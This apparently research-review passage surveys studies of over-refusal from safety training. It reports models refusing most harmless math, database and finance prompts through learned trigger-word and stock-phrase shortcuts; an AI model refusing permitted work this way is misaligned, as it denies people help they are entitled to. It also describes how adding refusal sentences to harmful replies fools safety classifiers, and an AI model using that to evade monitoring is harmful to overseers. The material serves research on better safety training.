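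| Harmless test prompts | Before training | Refusals only | With harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training prompts | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The last column is better evidence than the 100% figure, because the model in that column had also learned to answer some prompts. A model trained only on refusals may refuse everything, and the one behind the 100% figure refused 96% of even the loosest rewordings.

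In that column, rewording barely changed refusal when the content stayed the same. Refusal fell substantially only when the rewording dropped people, objects or actions from the request. So the model seems to have learned to associate refusal more with the subject matter of the harmful prompts than with their exact phrasing. By contrast, paraphrasing removed most of the false alarms from Wang and colleagues' probes.

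The rates before training were low because someone had already removed this model's refusals, and it answered 86% of the harmful requests in SorryBench. The new training may have partly restored the old refusal behavior, in which case the results would overstate how much a model can learn from 248 harmful examples. However, Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ordinary Llama-2 chat model, using a variant of the training in which refusals follow a short compliant opening. With harmless examples included, its refusal rate on the cleaned prompts rose from 22% to 67%.

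They also report that when a model refused an ordinary prompt, its activations were closer to those for the triggers than when it answered one. This is weak evidence about what caused the refusals, because they compared activations at the final token, where refused prompts may already have similar activations because the model is about to refuse.

Some of the over-refusal is too broad for triggers to explain easily. After training with Alpaca as the harmless data, the Llama-3 model refused 57.22% of the ordinary dialogue prompts in Koala, 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, and 99.1% of a set of database questions. Xue and colleagues point out that database terms such as "drop" and "inject" sound dangerous, but school mathematics has few such words. The model may have learned to answer prompts that resemble Alpaca and to refuse most others.

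To reduce over-refusal, the researchers replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with the 248 cleaned prompts, each paired with an answer. The refusal rate on Koala fell from 57.22% to 21.11%, while the share of SorryBench requests that the model answered rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. The match had to be close, since training on the rewordings that may drop one detail only lowered the Koala refusal rate to 54.56%. The researchers calculated all these figures by searching replies for stock phrases, so they probably counted some apologetic answers as refusals.

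### Stock refusals and reasons

What a model learns to refuse depends on the replies in its training data as well as the requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests fixed and changed only how the replies declined them. A typical reply in their data opens with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and then gives a reason. They made versions with only the stock refusal, only the reason, or both, and trained base models on 256 of these examples along with 1,024 from Alpaca.

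They also varied how specific the reasons were. For a request about counterfeit money, a request-specific reason is that counterfeiting money is illegal, while a generic one is only that this kind of behaviour is illegal. The table gives the share of prompts the trained models answered. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

| Training replies | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful |
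|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Generic reason only | 66% | 2% | 69% | 3% |
| Request-specific reason only | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Leaving the stock refusal out of safety training made both models answer many more harmless prompts. A plausible explanation is that a stock refusal is nearly the same for every harmful request, so the model only has to tell two groups of prompts apart to produce it, and an alarming word may be enough for that. But the model has to identify what the user wants to do before it can give a specific reason for refusing, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal.

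A control supports this explanation. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 71% for reasons alone. That was almost as few as with stock refusals and reasons together. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, so the fixed opening seems to cause much of the drop. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the figure to 55%, still well below that for reasons alone.

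Another experiment paired the stock refusal with a single word. In one version, only replies to requests containing "shoot" began with a stock refusal, and the rest gave reasons alone. The trained model answered 72% of new harmless prompts containing "shoot", compared with 88% to 90% for models whose stock refusals accompanied other words. This is direct evidence that training can attach refusal to a word. The effect was less clear for "money", where the share answered fell from 60% to 36% when stock refusals accompanied that word, but also fell to 42% when they accompanied any of the other words. Each percentage is based on only 50 prompts.

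Reasons cut to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, still worked much better than stock refusals, so length does not explain the main result. The advantage also held in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

A model could also answer more harmless prompts just by refusing less of everything. Signal detection theory separates greater leniency from better discrimination with a measure called $d'$:

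$$d' = z(\text{share of harmless prompts answered}) - z(\text{share of harmful prompts answered}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Llama, the rates in the table give a $d'$ of 1.77 for stock refusals with reasons and 2.11 for reasons alone, so dropping the stock refusal does seem to improve discrimination. For Mistral the measure needs AdvBench as the harmful set, because the 0% in the table has no finite $z$. There the improvement is smaller, from 2.30 to 2.43.

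The benefit of request-specific reasons is less certain. Llama's $d'$ is nearly the same with generic reasons (2.47) as with specific ones (2.49), but with AdvBench as the harmful set, it rises from 2.29 with generic reasons to 2.59 with specific ones. These values are rough because a handful of harmful prompts can shift them noticeably. Specific reasons may help a model distinguish harmful requests from those that only look harmful, but part of their effect seems to be that the model answers more requests of both kinds.

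### The language of refusal in safety classifiers

Companies also run separate classifiers that check whether a model's reply is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used training sets and found that these classifiers can learn a related shortcut.

| Training set | Refusals among replies to harmful prompts | Refusals labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
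| WildGuardMix | 10,651 | 0 |
| GR-Train | 19,750 | 114 |

Developers often collect safe replies from models trained to refuse and harmful replies from models without that training. In the resulting data, recognising refusals separates safe replies from harmful ones almost as well as recognising harmlessness does. These training sets have few or no replies that contain a refusal but still go on to give dangerous instructions.

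To test for the shortcut, Feng and colleagues added refusal sentences to harmful replies without removing the harmful content. For 37.7% of the harmful replies, at least one of three added sentences changed the verdict of a classifier trained on WildGuardMix from harmful to harmless. Unrelated or neutral sentences did so for 0.7%. Two classifiers trained on data derived from another set, Aegis2, were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to these control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe replies that explain the harm or redirect the user as well as plain refusals. Varied safe replies may therefore weaken the shortcut, though the classifiers also differ in other ways.

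The shortcut is partly separate from the ability to recognise a refusal. Suppressing a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons in seven classifiers cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, while scores for recognising refusals changed by at most about two points. Until such repairs are common, studies that score replies with these classifiers may miss some harmful replies that also contain a refusal.

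### Harm without the vocabulary

Moderation systems can make the same kind of mistake with offensive words. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that such systems both wrongly flag some speech and miss real harm because they judge vocabulary and form more than what a message does. They illustrate this with pairs of sentences from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detection. In one pair, the same profanity expresses hostility to women in one sentence and praise for an idea in the other. In another pair, "queer" appears in an attack on someone and in a sentence about fighting for queer rights.

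Their own test compared two larger groups of HateCheck texts. One group expresses hatred without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The other is harmless but resembles hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to criticise it. Offensive words are therefore a poor guide to which of these texts are hateful, and the English results show how much different systems rely on them.

| System | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Ranking or accuracy |
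|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Individual native speakers | – | – | 0.99 |

The last column gives AUROC for the learned systems, and average accuracy on the two groups for the keyword list and the people. Guessing would score 0.5 on either measure. The keyword list does worse than guessing, as expected, because the harmless texts contain more of the marked words. The toxicity classifier does barely better than guessing, which is further reason not to treat a toxicity score as a measure of harm.

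Across 11 languages, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language scored reliably below native speakers. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still rely largely on form. That seems too strong for the larger ones, because a system that relied mainly on vocabulary could hardly reach 0.84 or 0.87 on the English texts. In Arabic, however, neither exceeded 0.59. The three guard models were also tested outside their intended task, which is judging requests to a chatbot. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems.

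Whether a message is harmful can depend on who sent it. The researchers imagine a message telling a 13-year-old not to mention their chats to her mother. It may be part of grooming if an adult stranger sent it, or concern a surprise present if an older sibling did. No classifier could tell these cases apart from the message alone, however closely its training data matched the wording of harmful and harmless examples.

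### Recognising harm and producing it

A model that learns to refuse based on superficial cues may still recognise harm when asked about it directly. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether recognising harm, refusing and writing harmful replies depend on the same weights. They disabled the weights that support one ability and measured the effect on the others.

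To choose the weights, they collected harmful replies from a version of the model with its refusals disabled. They then calculated a score for each weight $W$:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is smaller when the model finds the harmful reply more probable. Setting a weight to zero changes $\mathcal{L}$ by about $-I(W)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises $\mathcal{L}$ by about 0.1 and makes the harmful reply less probable. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except any that also mattered for answering Alpaca prompts.

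The researchers removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmfulness of replies fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they wrote a compliant opening for the model to continue. Removing an equal number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful replies of other kinds, such as hate speech.

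The pruned models could still usually recognise harm. When asked whether requests were harmful, the pruned Llama labelled all the harmful ones correctly, but it also labelled 32% of the harmless ones as harmful, up from 2% before pruning. In Qwen2.5-14B, that error rate rose only from 0% to 8%, while the share of harmful requests it recognised fell from 99% to 90%. Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely preserved, which is fair for Qwen but somewhat overstates the result for Llama.

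The reverse test showed a closer link between recognition and refusal. After the researchers removed weights that support refusal, Qwen recognised 63% of harmful requests instead of 99%, and Llama called 39% of harmless requests harmful. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop refusing, the models' harmfulness scores barely changed. The results may differ because fine-tuning and removing weights are different interventions, and because a score computed from activations can stay the same while the model's answers get worse.

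Safety training seems to make the ability to write harmful replies easier to remove. Orgad and colleagues pruned OLMo-3-7B after successive stages of training, with refusal disabled, and allowed its score on a general knowledge test to fall by at most 10 points. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after preference training. Earlier work on toxicity suggested that preference training mainly changes which outputs are likely, but this result suggests a deeper change in how the model produces them. The comparison can't show that preference training itself caused the larger reduction, because the stages differ in more than their training method.

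The method has the usual weakness of comparing AdvBench with Alpaca, which is that weights that matter only for AdvBench might support writing about certain subjects as much as writing something harmful. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The researchers attribute this to the questions' similarity to financial requests that models learn to refuse. In Llama, at least, the pruned weights are tied partly to subject matter, as were the refusals in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

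Orgad and colleagues say that the weights they found are necessary for harmful replies but not sufficient, and that safety training builds a "refusal gate" in front of abilities it leaves mostly unchanged. Their experiments provide less evidence about whether a request's harmfulness or its wording triggers refusal.

### Training refusal to follow harm

A developer could reply that these are faults in particular training sets. If harmful and harmless examples shared the same topics and phrasing, only the harm would predict whether the model should refuse, so the model would have to learn to use it. In the invented data, adding enough harmless requests that contain "can you help me" would make the phrase useless as a cue.

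Xue and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct test of this reply, because JailbreakBench has a harmless set written in the same format as its harmful one. The difference between the two refusal rates shows how much refusal depends on harm when the format is similar. These are the rates for the Llama-3 model, with the difference calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
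|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Supervised, with Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 4 points |
| Supervised, with cleaned prompts | 97% | 56% | 41 points |
| Reinforcement learning, with Alpaca | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| Reinforcement learning, with cleaned prompts | 95% | 18% | 77 points |

Supervised training with Alpaca taught the model to refuse almost everything in this format. Matched harmless prompts made refusal depend much more on harm, and so did reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on a check of its reply instead of giving it a fixed reply to imitate. Combining the two worked best in this format, but the resulting model answered 25.33% of SorryBench's harmful requests, compared with 8.22% for the model trained by reinforcement learning with Alpaca.

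*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found a smaller trade-off in a different set-up. Adding harmless counterparts of harmful prompts to the training data cut refusal of new harmless prompts near the boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. This is more than a general drop in refusals, because $d'$, which measures how well refusals separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, rose from 1.84 to 2.89. The paper claims an improvement only for prompts close to the kind of pairs it measured.

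Matched prompts can also introduce new shortcuts. GPT-4o's harmless filing-cabinet request contains "legally and securely", and a model trained on many such prompts might learn to answer requests because they contain reassuring words. Testing on new pairs made the same way would not expose this shortcut. A better test would put the reassuring words in harmful requests and leave them out of harmless ones.

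Having a model reason before it answers isn't enough either. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts did not close the gap between the models in Kim and Kim's study. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that reasoning models also learn shortcuts from safety training, tying refusal to sensitive keywords and to prompt templates common in safety data. Its method for weakening those shortcuts cut over-refusal by more than 58% in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so better training can help reasoning models too.

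On balance, the reply is right that training can make refusal depend more on harm, but it is less convincing as a claim that the problem is solved. Even with matched data, Xue and colleagues' Llama-3 model refused more than half of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench under both methods. Most of these experiments also use small open models and a few hundred safety examples, far fewer than a company would use for a commercial assistant.

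None of them varied how polite the requests were, but results from HateCheck hint at how training might shape a model's response to tone. Four older hate-speech detectors classified harmless profanity almost perfectly but labeled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the detectors had seen plenty of harmless profanity in training and few reclaimed slurs. By the same reasoning, a chat model trained to answer many rude but harmless requests should learn not to refuse them just for being rude. Politeness could also come to trigger refusals. Xue and colleagues give "Can you help me", a fairly polite way to ask, as an example of a harmless phrase that training can tie to refusal. Whether politeness makes a model more or less likely to refuse may therefore depend on which requests were polite in its training data.
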